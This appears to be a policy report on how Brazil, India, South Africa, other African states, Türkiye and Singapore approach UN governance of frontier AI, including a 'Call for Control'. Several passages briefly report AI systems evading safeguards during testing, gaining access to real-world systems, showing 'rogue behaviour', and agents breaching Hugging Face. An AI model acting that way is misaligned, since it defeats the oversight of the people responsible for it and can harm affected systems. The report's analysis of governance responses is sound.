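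Brazil's claim to sovereignty can be compatible with controls on frontier AI. Most such controls would apply to companies in the United States and China, and Brazil might gain from an agreement that gave its regulator a right to see test results for foreign models sold in Brazil. Lula has not publicly proposed this. The sovereignty claim would become an obstacle if an agreement restricted who may build advanced models, or gave foreign inspectors powers over Brazilian laboratories and data centres.

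### The BRICS statement of July 2025

Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025 and hosted its leaders in Rio de Janeiro, where they adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI on 6 July. The group includes China, Russia, India, South Africa and Indonesia. The statement is the most detailed AI text that Brazil has negotiated with both China, a leading builder of frontier models, and several other middle powers.

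The leaders agreed that AI governance should reduce potential risks and meet the needs of all countries, with the UN at its core. They asked for capacity-building and wider access to technology, and they supported each country's right to regulate AI within its own borders. The statement also addresses fair competition, data protection, and fair payment for those whose material companies use. It includes all four of Lula's main claims and, like resolution 79/325 the following month, covers only non-military AI.

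The statement is much less specific on frontier risk. Its provisions are guidelines, so no developer has to test a model before release or report a serious incident. The leaders did not set a level of capability at which a model would need extra safeguards or create a body that could investigate a model. China's participation may be one reason, since such rules would have applied to Chinese laboratories. Brazil's own priorities are another. Lula linked the declaration in New Delhi to better public services, jobs and income, and did not mention dangerous capabilities.

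In September 2025, Lula told the other BRICS leaders that they had approved important decisions on AI governance, climate and health in Rio (Lula da Silva, 2025, *Discurso do presidente Lula na Cúpula Virtual do BRICS*). These decisions were non-binding guidelines, but they are still good evidence that Brazil can get China, Russia and India to agree on a text about AI. They are weaker evidence of what Brazil would have written alone because, like a Group of 77 statement, they were agreed jointly.

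Brazil's position differs from that of its negotiating group, the Group of 77, on human rights. Lula called in 2024 for AI that respects human rights, and in New Delhi he cited protecting human rights online as a reason to regulate technology companies. The Group of 77 did not mention human rights in its Geneva statement.

Russia's draft resolution of November 2026 supported a central role for the UN, digital sovereignty and technology transfer, all close to what the BRICS leaders had endorsed in their statement 16 months earlier. Brazil probably had few objections to those parts of the draft, whichever way it voted.

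### Testing, incident reporting and loss of control

The strongest text on frontier AI risk that Brazil has joined is the Bletchley Declaration, which was agreed outside the UN. Brazil, 27 other countries and the European Union endorsed it in November 2023 at the first AI safety summit, in Britain. The governments warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, and said that their developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. The declaration is not binding, but Brazil's endorsement shows that it was willing to recognise the danger when others proposed the wording.

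Lula has not given these risks the same prominence in his own speeches. The harms he listed in New Delhi were autonomous weapons, hate speech, disinformation, child sexual abuse material, violence against women, insecure work and election manipulation. He compared AI with nuclear technology and genetic engineering, which can also improve life or endanger it. He did not mention biological or cyber misuse or the loss of human control, and he did not call for testing before release or for international reporting of incidents.

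Four months later, in a speech in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul on 25 June 2026, Lula did speak about loss of control, describing AI as a monster that could escape human control, according to Emilio (2026), in *Lula alerta para risco da IA*. R7's *Lula diz que inteligência artificial é ‘um monstro’* (2026) has the same wording, but Jornal de Brasília's headline has him saying that it "will" escape, which is a prediction rather than a warning. R7 also reports that he thought the technology might come to regulate itself, and that he called for more training in strategic professions.

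The remark shows that the Brazilian president takes the idea seriously enough to raise it before a domestic audience. It is poor evidence of what Brazil would support in a negotiation, because he was not speaking to other governments and because training more professionals would do little to restrain a model built abroad.

Brazil's Senate has gone further, approving a bill that would require companies to assess the risks of their systems and report serious incidents to the authorities. The UN has struggled to agree on international versions of both measures. If Congress passes the bill, Brazil could propose international incident reporting as an extension of its own law. This would also be easier to reconcile with its position on sovereignty than a new supervisory agency.

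### The Call for Control and the October election

Lula addressed the Assembly the day after Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control, which did not list Brazil as a supporter. He asked for rules on AI, but in Xinhua's account of the speech he did not mention the Call or explain why Brazil had not joined. The November count of 32 supporting states came without a list of names, so it does not show whether Brazil has joined since.

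Lula's other statements suggest a few possible reasons. Brazil may object to a text that two rich countries wrote outside the UN, although it endorsed the British-led Bletchley Declaration. It may worry that tighter control of frontier models would leave it more dependent on the countries that already have them, which would fit his campaign promise of a Brazilian AI. The timing may have mattered too, because the first round of the presidential election was less than two weeks away and a new foreign commitment offered him little political benefit at home. The second reason best fits what he was saying that month, but he has not given it as his reason.

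Lula won the election, and Brazil's position did not visibly change. On 26 October, *Бразилия разработает свой ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, quoted him as saying that Brazil would develop its own AI so as not to depend on China or the United States. He had taken the same position in September, before the vote. His new term starts in January 2027, so he will still be president for the second Global Dialogue and the review of the Compact.

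## India's position

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that India believes "in the right of each nation, to shape its eco-system", with AI models and deployment strategies that suit its own goals. He also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South, according to Business Standard's *Nations should shape own AI ecosystems, says EAM Jaishankar at UNGA* (2026).

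Jaishankar said that misuse of AI was sharpening bias and weakening mutual respect, and that technology had become a source of anxiety. The published passages do not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Elsewhere in New York that week, he spoke more generally of preparing for AI's consequences and addressing its risks, according to IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026).

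Taken literally, the principle protects the United States and China as much as India, since they are also building their own models. It would rule out an agreement that reserved advanced AI for a few approved countries, but not necessarily common safety tests, because a government can develop its own models and still submit them to those tests. Jaishankar did not say whether India would accept such tests.

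### Computing power and American models

At the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India had 38,000 GPUs, the processors that AI models run on, and would install 24,000 more within six months. The government offers this computing power cheaply to start-ups, according to the transcript in Digital Watch. This public programme is large for a developing country, but the biggest American developers use far more GPUs, and India still relies on foreign companies for the most capable models.

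In June 2026 Washington restricted access to models from the American developer Anthropic, and Indian officials asked what would happen to India's access in a future dispute. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's electronics and IT ministry, said that India could build models such as Anthropic's Claude into its digital infrastructure only if nobody could cut them off abruptly. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that American officials promised trusted partners consistent access. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) also reports the pledge, which came as the American-led Pax Silica initiative was adding members.

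India had already raised access at the UN in September 2025, when Sibi George, a senior foreign ministry official, told the Security Council that states should avoid stigmatising technologies and must not restrict access to them for development. The full statement is in the Permanent Mission of India's *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* (2025). He did not distinguish between restrictions that one government imposes for its own advantage and those that many governments might agree on for safety. Either kind, such as an American export order or an international safety rule, could cut off an Indian hospital's access to a foreign model it relied on.

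India's need for American technology may also affect its tone. Lula has attacked "techno-oligarchs" in the General Assembly, whereas Jaishankar named no company or country when he spoke about AI.

### Digital public infrastructure as an export

India's main offer to other developing countries is its experience with digital public infrastructure, shared systems for identity, payments and data that governments sponsor and private firms can build on. In New Delhi, Modi cited UPI, India's instant payment system, and the platform that scheduled its Covid vaccinations. Jaishankar had said in 2025 that much of the Global South looked to these systems for inspiration, according to Outlook Business' *Global South Looks Upto India and its Role in Global AI Landscape* (2025).

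Negotiators left the UN advisory body's proposed network of AI training centres out of the Global Digital Compact. When Secretary-General António Guterres later invited governments to offer centres for such a network, India put forward the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The institute held the first workshop in November 2025, and participants produced an outline of a charter.

A month later, India's UN ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, described the plan in the Permanent Mission of India's *Briefing on "Towards a Network for Inclusive AI Capacity Development"* (2025). He said there could be "no better framework multilaterally than the United Nations" for bringing computing power, data, skills and safety to every country, but that the UN Secretariat could not do this by itself and member states had to take the lead. India can draw on experience from its technical cooperation programme,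 which has trained nearly 200,000 officials from more than 160 countries.

The network is among the most concrete contributions any middle power has made to the UN's work on AI. It also suits India politically, because it lets the government lead other developing countries without asking anything of American companies, and joining does not oblige a country to regulate AI.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

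When the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 in August 2025, India relied on the Group of 77 to speak for it on AI. The UN summary of the meeting includes no separate Indian statement on the resolution.

Parvathaneni gave India's own view on 19 June 2026, when the Panel's co-chairs briefed the Assembly. He aligned India with the Group of 77 and asked for "strict adherence" to the mandate that governments had negotiated. He said that risks deserved rigorous study but should not become the Panel's sole focus, and that the Panel should give equal attention to how developing countries could benefit from AI. He also wanted it to avoid "policy prescription", according to the Permanent Mission of India's *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026).

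The Group of 77 initially wanted governments to sit in the Panel's plenary, while India defended an independent body limited to science. Both approaches would stop experts from telling governments what to do. India's approach would also limit how much the Panel could focus on frontier AI, because the Panel's 40 experts cannot study everything in depth.

India's minister of state for external affairs, Kirti Vardhan Singh, was more supportive of governance at the Geneva Dialogue in July. He said it must rest on human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse, according to The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*. India, like Brazil, went further on human rights than the Group of 77. Singh also said that "glaring capacity gaps" had to close before the Global South could take a meaningful part in AI governance. If other governments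 agreed to close those gaps first, rules for frontier models might have to wait for years.

Singh called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", although governments had given it no power to make decisions. India's plans for the current session are more cautious. In *India’s Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA*, the Permanent Mission of India says it will argue for the "primacy of Member States" in building an inclusive framework for AI. On internet governance, the same paper supports a model in which companies and civil society share the work with governments. India seems to want governments to have more control over AI than over the internet.

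### The New Delhi declaration

The AI Impact Summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley in 2023 and the first in the Global South. According to eNCA's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), 86 countries supported the summit's declaration when India released it. The list of supporters published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

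The United States, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration of India's AI summit. This was a diplomatic success for India, because the United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Mexico also endorsed India's declaration, but South Africa, Türkiye and Pakistan did not. South Africa and Türkiye later signed the Call for Control, whose sponsors, Norway and Finland, had endorsed India's declaration.

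India won this support with a text that commits governments to very little. Its seven themes include skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources, and each comes with a voluntary platform or set of principles. In most cases the governments only "take note" of these platforms and principles.

The declaration's theme closest to safety is "Secure and Trusted AI". Under this theme, the governments recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that enable innovation, and said that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important. A Trusted AI Commons will collect tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can use. The declaration does not require any government or company to test a model or report an incident, and it does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

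The New Delhi text probably understates what India could support. India had accepted stronger language when it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. As the summit's host, it had to find wording that everyone would accept, and the American government had by then turned against international oversight of AI.

Modi's own speech at the summit supports this reading. He asked for safety rules that people could see and verify, a "glass box" instead of a black box. He also retold the paper clip problem, a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up the world's resources. He concluded that AI needs clear human values and guidance. This is the basic worry behind loss of control, and he raised it in front of other heads of government, whereas Lula spoke of it mainly at home. But Modi proposed no way to enforce safety rules and did not say who should verify them.

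### BRICS under Indian chairmanship

India also chaired BRICS in 2026. The group's foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May and called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible and keep AI systems safe, secure, reliable and inclusive, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026).

The leaders adopted their own declaration on 12 September. Its opening paragraphs, reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), support the UN's central role in the international system and respect for the "diversity of national systems and development pathways". *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the leaders recognised "immense opportunities" in AI for growth and sustainable development. The article mentions no AI risks,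 but such a short summary of a long declaration may well omit them.

These are joint texts, like the 2025 Rio statement, though India had more influence than most members over the agenda and drafting. The May document is close to what Indian officials say at the UN. It puts access first and discusses safety in general terms. Nine days after the leaders' declaration, Norway and Finland launched a text with the opposite emphasis.

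### Autonomous weapons and military AI

India has opposed UN action on AI most openly over autonomous weapons. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on them by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. India voted against it, alongside Belarus, Mali and Russia. The resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them, and did not ban any weapons.

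India objected to the forum. It has long argued that talks belong in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and it gave this as the reason for its 2023 vote. The Convention's parties decide by consensus, so India can block an outcome there, while in the Assembly it could only register its dissent. The Convention also includes the main military powers, and India argues that rules without them would achieve little. Indian diplomats have also called negotiations on a new treaty premature, so India's preference for the Convention helps it avoid early limits on its own forces.

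India's votes have since softened. In 2024 it abstained on an Assembly resolution calling for two days of consultations in New York. In 2025 it neither opposed the text nor abstained. The resolutions may have changed more than India's position did, because the 2025 text sent the subject back to the Convention.

India has been more positive about broader discussions of military AI. Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament on India's delegation, told the First Committee in October that India had co-sponsored the exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. She added that India has its own framework for judging whether AI in defence is trustworthy, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026).

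In the Security Council in 2025, George supported global efforts to "appropriately regulate" the development and use of military AI. He also said states should settle arms control in "the appropriate forums", pointing to the General Assembly and the UN Disarmament Commission, where every member state has a seat. India has no permanent seat on the Council and is seeking an elected one for 2028–29.

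### Is India's resistance confined to defence?

India has objected to civilian UN texts as well as rules that affect its armed forces, so a civilian agreement on frontier AI could also face resistance from New Delhi. In November 2025 India expressed a reservation about a resolution on human rights and digital technologies because the text condemned internet shutdowns unequivocally. Its diplomat said the wording lacked nuance (Permanent Mission of India, *Explanation of Position on the resolution "Promotion and protection of human rights"*, 2025). Indian authorities often shut down the internet during unrest. India had also objected to the draft Compact, another civilian text, in August 2024.

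India accepts binding UN rules in other areas. It is a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and all five of its protocols. It supports a stronger Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit chemical plants in member states, including India. According to its priorities paper, it is also ratifying a treaty on marine life in the high seas and helping to negotiate a UN convention on tax. India proposed a comprehensive convention on terrorism in 1996 and still wants one.

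India seems to judge a rule by who writes it and whether it applies equally to all states. It says it wants nuclear disarmament that is "universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable". It has not joined the nuclear test ban treaty but keeps a voluntary moratorium on tests. It accepts inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty, which bans the same weapons for everyone. It resists texts that would let outsiders judge its internal security or would move a military question to a forum where it can be outvoted.

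This explanation suggests that India would resist a licensing system for frontier AI designed by the countries that have the strongest models. It might accept common tests for all developers, particularly if Indian institutions helped to design them. Concern about terrorism could interest India in testing frontier models. The priorities paper calls for action against terrorists' misuse of AI, and India sponsors an annual General Assembly resolution on preventing terrorists from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Indian officials have not yet connected these concerns to frontier model testing.

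### Has India explained its absence from the Call for Control?

India has not publicly explained why it stayed out of the Call. The Call's proposals include testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and a study of whether to create an international institution, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. Two days after the launch, Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reported alongside news of the Call that Jaishankar had asked for a larger role for the Global South, but this was not given as a reason for staying out. He also chaired a meeting of developing countries that week and warned against new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026).

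Concern about access to American models may explain why India did not sign the Call. India had spent part of the summer seeking guarantees that it would not lose those models, and testing before release could give others another reason to delay or withhold them. Signing might also have irritated Washington while India was relying on its assurances. Both explanations are inferences, and neither would stop India from endorsing the Call later. An objection to two governments writing the Call outside the UN fits the record less well and cannot be the whole reason, since India had gathered 90 states behind its own declaration outside the UN.

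At the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, India intends to press for transparency, equity and inclusivity within the UN, with the aim of "democratising AI resources". Its priorities paper does not mention frontier models.

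## The positions of South Africa and other African states

Before its president signed the Call for Control, South Africa explained why it wanted control of frontier AI. On 13 September 2026, eight days before the Call's launch, Cyril Ramaphosa told the BRICS summit in New Delhi that governments should listen to the people who build the most powerful systems. He said these developers were warning of advanced cyber operations, help with making biological weapons, and systems that people might find difficult to control. He also listed manipulation, mass surveillance and disruption of employment, according to *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), a report by the government news agency SAnews.

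Ramaphosa cited AI developers' own views to support oversight, whereas Brazil's president attacks technology companies as oligarchs. South Africa agrees with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, that AI companies should face external checks, audits and government oversight, SAnews reported. Ramaphosa said such oversight was already standard in aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and finance.

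He proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. He also wanted principles of human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that get stronger as models become more capable, and investment in "sovereign AI capacity" for developing countries. Much of this overlaps with the Call, whose signatories asked for independent evaluation and shared incident reports. Online searches turn up no South African document about the signature, but this speech is probably the best available explanation of it.

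A BRICS mechanism might reach Chinese laboratories, since China is a member, but American ones would be outside it. Ramaphosa spoke the day after the leaders adopted their joint declaration, too late to change it, and it is unclear whether any other member supported his idea. Two weeks earlier, the South African think tank SAIIA had described BRICS, in *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), as trying to move the debate from ethics that favour the global North to digital sovereignty and development rights. Ramaphosa supported sovereignty too, but he also asked the group to take up safety.

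South Africa's UN ambassador, Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, wanted the General Assembly session to end with a statement committing countries to develop a global framework for AI governance. He said that technology companies themselves had called for slower development because of uncontrolled models and "some rogue behaviour by AI systems" (Molobela, 2026, *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*). Nkosi cited these calls as a reason for concern but did not ask for a slowdown himself, and he did not say whether the framework should be binding.

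### What changed after the G20 presidency

South Africa put much less weight on dangerous models in 2025, when it chaired the G20. According to the Presidency of South Africa, Ramaphosa told a BRICS meeting that July that UN members had broadly endorsed a set of AI principles, which could serve as a basis for regulations and tools. He also announced a G20 task force whose title, "Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development", broadly reflected the government's interests at the time.

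The G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025, although the United States boycotted the summit. They committed to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with attention to human oversight, bias, privacy and data protection. They also welcomed an AI for Africa initiative, a voluntary platform to give the continent more computing power, training, data and AI capability of its own. The declaration does not require developers to test models or report incidents. South Africa could probably have supported a stronger text, as India probably could have at its own summit three months later.

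Even allowing for that, the South African government's emphasis had changed by September 2026. Intervening events are the most likely cause, because both Ramaphosa and Nkosi based their case on the developers' warnings and Nkosi mentioned misbehaving systems. The Call's signatories also referred to AI systems that had evaded safeguards during testing and gained access to real-world systems. South Africa's support for strict control is therefore recent, and the country has not yet had to defend it in a negotiation where the measures would require it to give something up.

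South Africa's own contribution to the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026 is less well documented than the joint statements that covered the country. Uruguay spoke for the G77, to which nearly every African state belongs. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries that includes South Africa, Nigeria and Egypt, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and made seven requests in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

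Most of the South Centre's requests concern resources: a global fund, capacity-building, open-source AI, control over national data used for training, and technology transfer. It wanted governments to mandate technology sharing. This goes well beyond the General Assembly's resolutions, under which owners share technology only on mutually agreed terms. Its one request on safety was that developing countries help set standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. It did not say how strict those frameworks should be. The statement does not commit the South Centre's members, but its request for a role in evaluation is close to what Ramaphosa asked of BRICS two months later.

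### How South Africa combines access with control

Foreign Minister Ronald Lamola's speech to the General Assembly on 24 September was mostly about inequality, debt and climate finance. On AI, he said that Africa has the world's largest reserves of critical minerals and a young population ready to work on AI research and "beneficiation at source", which means processing minerals in the countries that mine them (SAnews' *Inequality threatens promise of development and democracy* (2026)). He then asked for Africa to have a stronger role in shaping AI governance.

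Lamola made a similar argument about the Security Council. Conflicts in Africa take up much of the Council's agenda, yet no African country has a permanent seat. He said trust in multilateralism could not return without reform (SAnews, *UN reform critical to restoring trust in multilateralism*, 2026). In both cases he objected to decisions about Africa in which Africans have too little say. This complaint is compatible with strict rules if African governments help write them.

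Ramaphosa's BRICS proposal combined the government's demands for safety and access by asking for "simultaneous" investment in developing countries' AI capacity, so that neither had to come first. India, by contrast, wanted the capacity gaps closed first. The Call was also easier for South Africa to sign because its signatories promised to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access, and asked that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

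The safeguards that Ramaphosa wants for highly capable models would place little burden on South Africa at present, because they would apply almost entirely to companies outside Africa. Africa has about a fifth of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity, according to SABC News' *UN Global Dialogue on AI will write the rules*, an opinion article published before the Geneva meeting. The safeguards would conflict with his plan for sovereign capacity if that plan worked and an African developer built a model capable enough to be covered. He has not said whether African models should then meet the same requirements, though his proposal implies that they should.

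South Africa also had less reason than India to worry about offending Washington, because its relations with the United States were already poor. This may have made signing easier, although no South African official has said so.

The South African government says it doesn't want to choose between the powers. In August its communications minister, Solly Malatsi, rejected the idea that it must align with Washington or Beijing (van Rooyen, 2026, *Solly Malatsi stakes South Africa's AI future on staying neutral*). Ramaphosa's conduct in September was consistent with that. At the BRICS summit he backed a Chinese plan on AI (Patel, 2026, *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks*) and cited an American executive in support of oversight. He then signed the Call, a text by two Nordic governments. South Africa was also working with Norway, Spain and Brazil on a proposed International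 Panel on Inequality, so it had working relationships with one of the Call's sponsors and with a government that had not signed it.

### Kenya, Nigeria, DR Congo and others

Ramaphosa and President William Ruto of Kenya were the only African leaders on the launch list published by Finland's president. The list does not include reasons for signing, but Kenya's signature is unsurprising given its record. Kenya endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and a ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in 2024, and it was the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. It also supported India's much weaker summit declaration and, according to Jahangir and Hendrix, the September declaration on multilateralism. Because Kenya signs so many texts, any one signature is weak evidence of its priorities. Its membership of the safety network is better evidence that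 it cares about testing.

Nigeria took the most sceptical line. Vice-President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement on 24 September, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war but said it could also transform health care, education, farming and government. Jahangir and Hendrix read this as a rejection of a risk-first approach, and their reading seems right.

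The published passages of Shettima's statement do not show that Nigeria rejects safety rules. In them, he does not name the Call or object to testing or incident reports. Nigeria had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. Its government may have changed its mind since, or it may still accept the danger but object to a debate that focuses on danger and neglects everything else. Still, "paranoia" is strong language for a national statement, and Nigeria would find it awkward to endorse a slowdown soon after using it.

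DR Congo's main concern was funding. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka said that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide", supported the Global Dialogue and backed a proposed fund for capacity-building. This request, though modest in tone, is difficult to grant because negotiators had dropped such a fund from the Global Digital Compact in 2024.

Like Lamola, Suminwa linked AI infrastructure to minerals, and she mentioned cobalt. DR Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 its government suspended exports for several months and then imposed quotas to support the price. Using cobalt to influence AI rules would be harder, because the metal goes mainly into batteries and a restriction would hurt makers of phones and electric cars long before it hurt an AI laboratory. In the published accounts, neither Suminwa nor Lamola threatened to withhold minerals. Both seem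 to have meant that countries supplying the materials should get more of the industry.

Rwanda has tried to lead on AI within Africa. In April 2025 it hosted a continental summit in Kigali, where dozens of African governments supported a declaration proposing a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. Rwanda had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so its absence from the Call's launch list does not suggest a general objection to safety texts.

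There is less evidence for the positions of Egypt and Ethiopia, and most of it comes from joint texts. Both joined BRICS in 2024, and in September 2025 the group's foreign ministers asked for AI governance under the UN that took account of national policies, sovereignty and equal access to resources, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). This shows what the two governments could accept in a group that includes China and Russia, but not what either would propose alone.

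| State | Endorsed Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | BRICS status | On the Call's launch list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | No | Member | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | None | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | Partner country | No |
| Rwanda | Yes | None | No |
| DR Congo | No | None | No |
| Egypt | No | Member | No |
| Ethiopia | No | Member | No |

Neither earlier support for a safety declaration nor BRICS membership predicts who signed the Call. Only one of the three African states that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration was on the 2026 list of signatories, which also included a BRICS member that had not endorsed the declaration. More African governments may have joined since.

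### How African states agree on a common text

African governments coordinate in two overlapping bodies. The African Union (AU) has 55 members, its own staff and regular meetings of ministers and heads of state. The African Group consists of the 54 African members of the UN, whose diplomats coordinate in New York and Geneva. A different ambassador chairs the group each month, and the AU's mission to the UN helps keep it in line with decisions taken at AU headquarters in Addis Ababa.

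An AU policy on technology normally starts with the AU Commission, whose staff write a draft with outside experts. Communications ministers discuss it in a specialised committee and send it to the Executive Council, where foreign ministers approve it. The heads of state decide especially important matters. Governments try to reach consensus at each stage, so a few determined objectors can usually get a sentence removed. The policy guides members, but each government decides whether to carry it out.

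African communications ministers endorsed the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in June 2024, and the African Union's Executive Council followed at a meeting in Accra on 18 and 19 July. The strategy aims to use AI for development, build capabilities, reduce risks, attract investment and encourage cooperation. The risks it covers are mainly discrimination, privacy, disinformation, lost jobs and harm to African cultures and languages. African governments wrote it two years before the Hugging Face breach, and it contains no position on who should test frontier models or when a developer should stop.

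The ministers also endorsed an African Digital Compact in June 2024, partly as a common contribution to the Global Digital Compact. But by the time the foreign ministers met in Accra, the UN co-facilitators had issued their third revision and other delegations had already objected to it. African diplomats could speak in New York without a formal AU decision, but a slow process at home makes it harder for them to propose detailed wording early in a negotiation.

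African delegations have coordinated successfully on procedure. In September 2024, 42 of them voted for the African Group's motion to block Russia's amendment to the Pact for the Future. African delegations were less united on Russia's AI resolution two years later. A common African Group text on testing or controlling frontier models, if one exists, is not easy to find.

African governments, by contrast, have a common position on Security Council reform that is detailed enough to negotiate from. Since 2005 the AU has asked for at least two permanent seats with the same privileges as the existing ones, including the veto, and five elected seats. A committee of ten heads of state promotes the position, and governments from across the continent repeat its terms. On AI, African governments agree that the continent must take part and needs resources, but they have not settled how many seats,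 how much money or what kind of rule would satisfy them.

African participants in a 2025 meeting run by the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, called inclusion "existential" and rejected passive dependency in favour of sovereignty and self-determination, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). They were not speaking for the African Group, but their demands are close to those African ministers make in New York.

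### Differences that would matter in a negotiation

Many differences between the African statements are matters of emphasis. South Africa talks about inequality, DR Congo about a fund and Nigeria about the good that AI could do, and a single resolution could include all three. The references to minerals are compatible too. Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance* summarised South Africa's position as a request to take part, without mentioning that its president had signed the Call. Anyone who heard only this report would have noticed little difference between South Africa and its neighbours.

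Safety testing would probably cause more disagreement if it delayed the release of models in Africa. South Africa has accepted mandatory testing before release in principle. Nigeria has not publicly rejected it, but a government that wants its companies and schools to use AI quickly could object if tests kept new models out of the country. Negotiators might reduce this disagreement by requiring developers to share test results with all governments at once and by paying for African institutions to take part in the tests. Neither measure would help with a proposal to slow AI development, because Nigeria's objection to "paranoia" would apply to it directly.

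The order of commitments would also matter. Ramaphosa wants investment and safeguards together, so he could support a safety agreement that came with credible funding. Governments that put capacity-building first could insist on funding before accepting any obligation, and donors could refuse to pay until the obligations are in place. The African Group could agree on general language about funding and obligations, but it would have to choose an order once a draft set deadlines.

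All of these states would find it harder to accept an agreement that limited who may build advanced models. South Africa wants stronger safeguards for more capable systems, but it also wants developing countries to have sovereign AI. Egypt and Ethiopia have joined BRICS texts that defend national sovereignty, and Kenya signed the Call on the understanding that it would not reduce access. Common tests for every developer would leave African countries free to build models later, whereas a permanent list of approved countries would not. Nigeria and South Africa would probably agree on this, despite their very different speeches in September.

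## The positions of other middle powers

In September 2026, Türkiye and Singapore went further than South Africa by asking for a treaty on AI. Most other middle powers that have spoken at the UN want something less demanding, such as a fair share of the technology, voluntary standards or rules for military AI alone. Argentina wants governments to regulate as little as possible.

Türkiye, Singapore, Pakistan, South Korea, Japan and Argentina all spoke about AI in New York as recently as September 2026. For Indonesia, Mexico, Canada, Australia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the best available evidence is mostly what they told the Security Council in September 2025, almost a year before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. These governments may have grown more worried since. The transcripts in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*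 come from speech recognition software, so they are more reliable for a speaker's main points than for the exact words.

### Türkiye and Singapore want a treaty

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that a common legal framework for AI was long overdue. He asked governments to speed up work on an international convention, according to Haberler's *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'dan BM Genel Kurulu'nda yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish news report. The UN had not opened negotiations on one. The published passages of his speech include no details on what the convention would prohibit, whether it would cover armed forces or who would check that states complied.

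In the 2025 Council debate, a Turkish deputy foreign minister said that states should not compete over military AI and called the UN the perfect platform for cooperation. He added that efforts to make its use responsible should not hold back research and development. Türkiye has also supported both great powers' texts on civilian AI. It was an early sponsor of the 2024 American resolution, and its foreign ministry says that Türkiye co-sponsored the Chinese one too.

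The Turkish government has not said what it hopes to gain from a treaty, so the two motives suggested here are inferences. It may want influence over AI rules, many of which were written by governments in the G7 and the European Union. Türkiye belongs to neither, but it would have an equal voice in UN negotiations. Its abstention on autonomous weapons in 2025 suggests that it may also prefer a convention that covers only civilian AI.

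Singapore made a more detailed proposal on 26 September, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that Balakrishnan said it was too late to ask for a pause while the United States and China were accelerating, and that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help more. He wanted common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

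In a framework convention, states first agree on a goal and a way of making decisions, and negotiate the detailed obligations later. The 1992 climate convention, for example, set up a yearly conference, and governments agreed on the first binding emission targets five years later. An AI convention of this kind could create a secretariat and regular meetings before states agreed which models need testing. That would make it easier to join, but states could belong to it for years without placing any duty on a developer.

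At an Asia Society event in New York, Balakrishnan cited the climate convention and the law of the sea as precedents. The United States never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea, although it follows much of it in practice. An American absence would weaken an AI convention more, because many of the companies it would need to reach are American.

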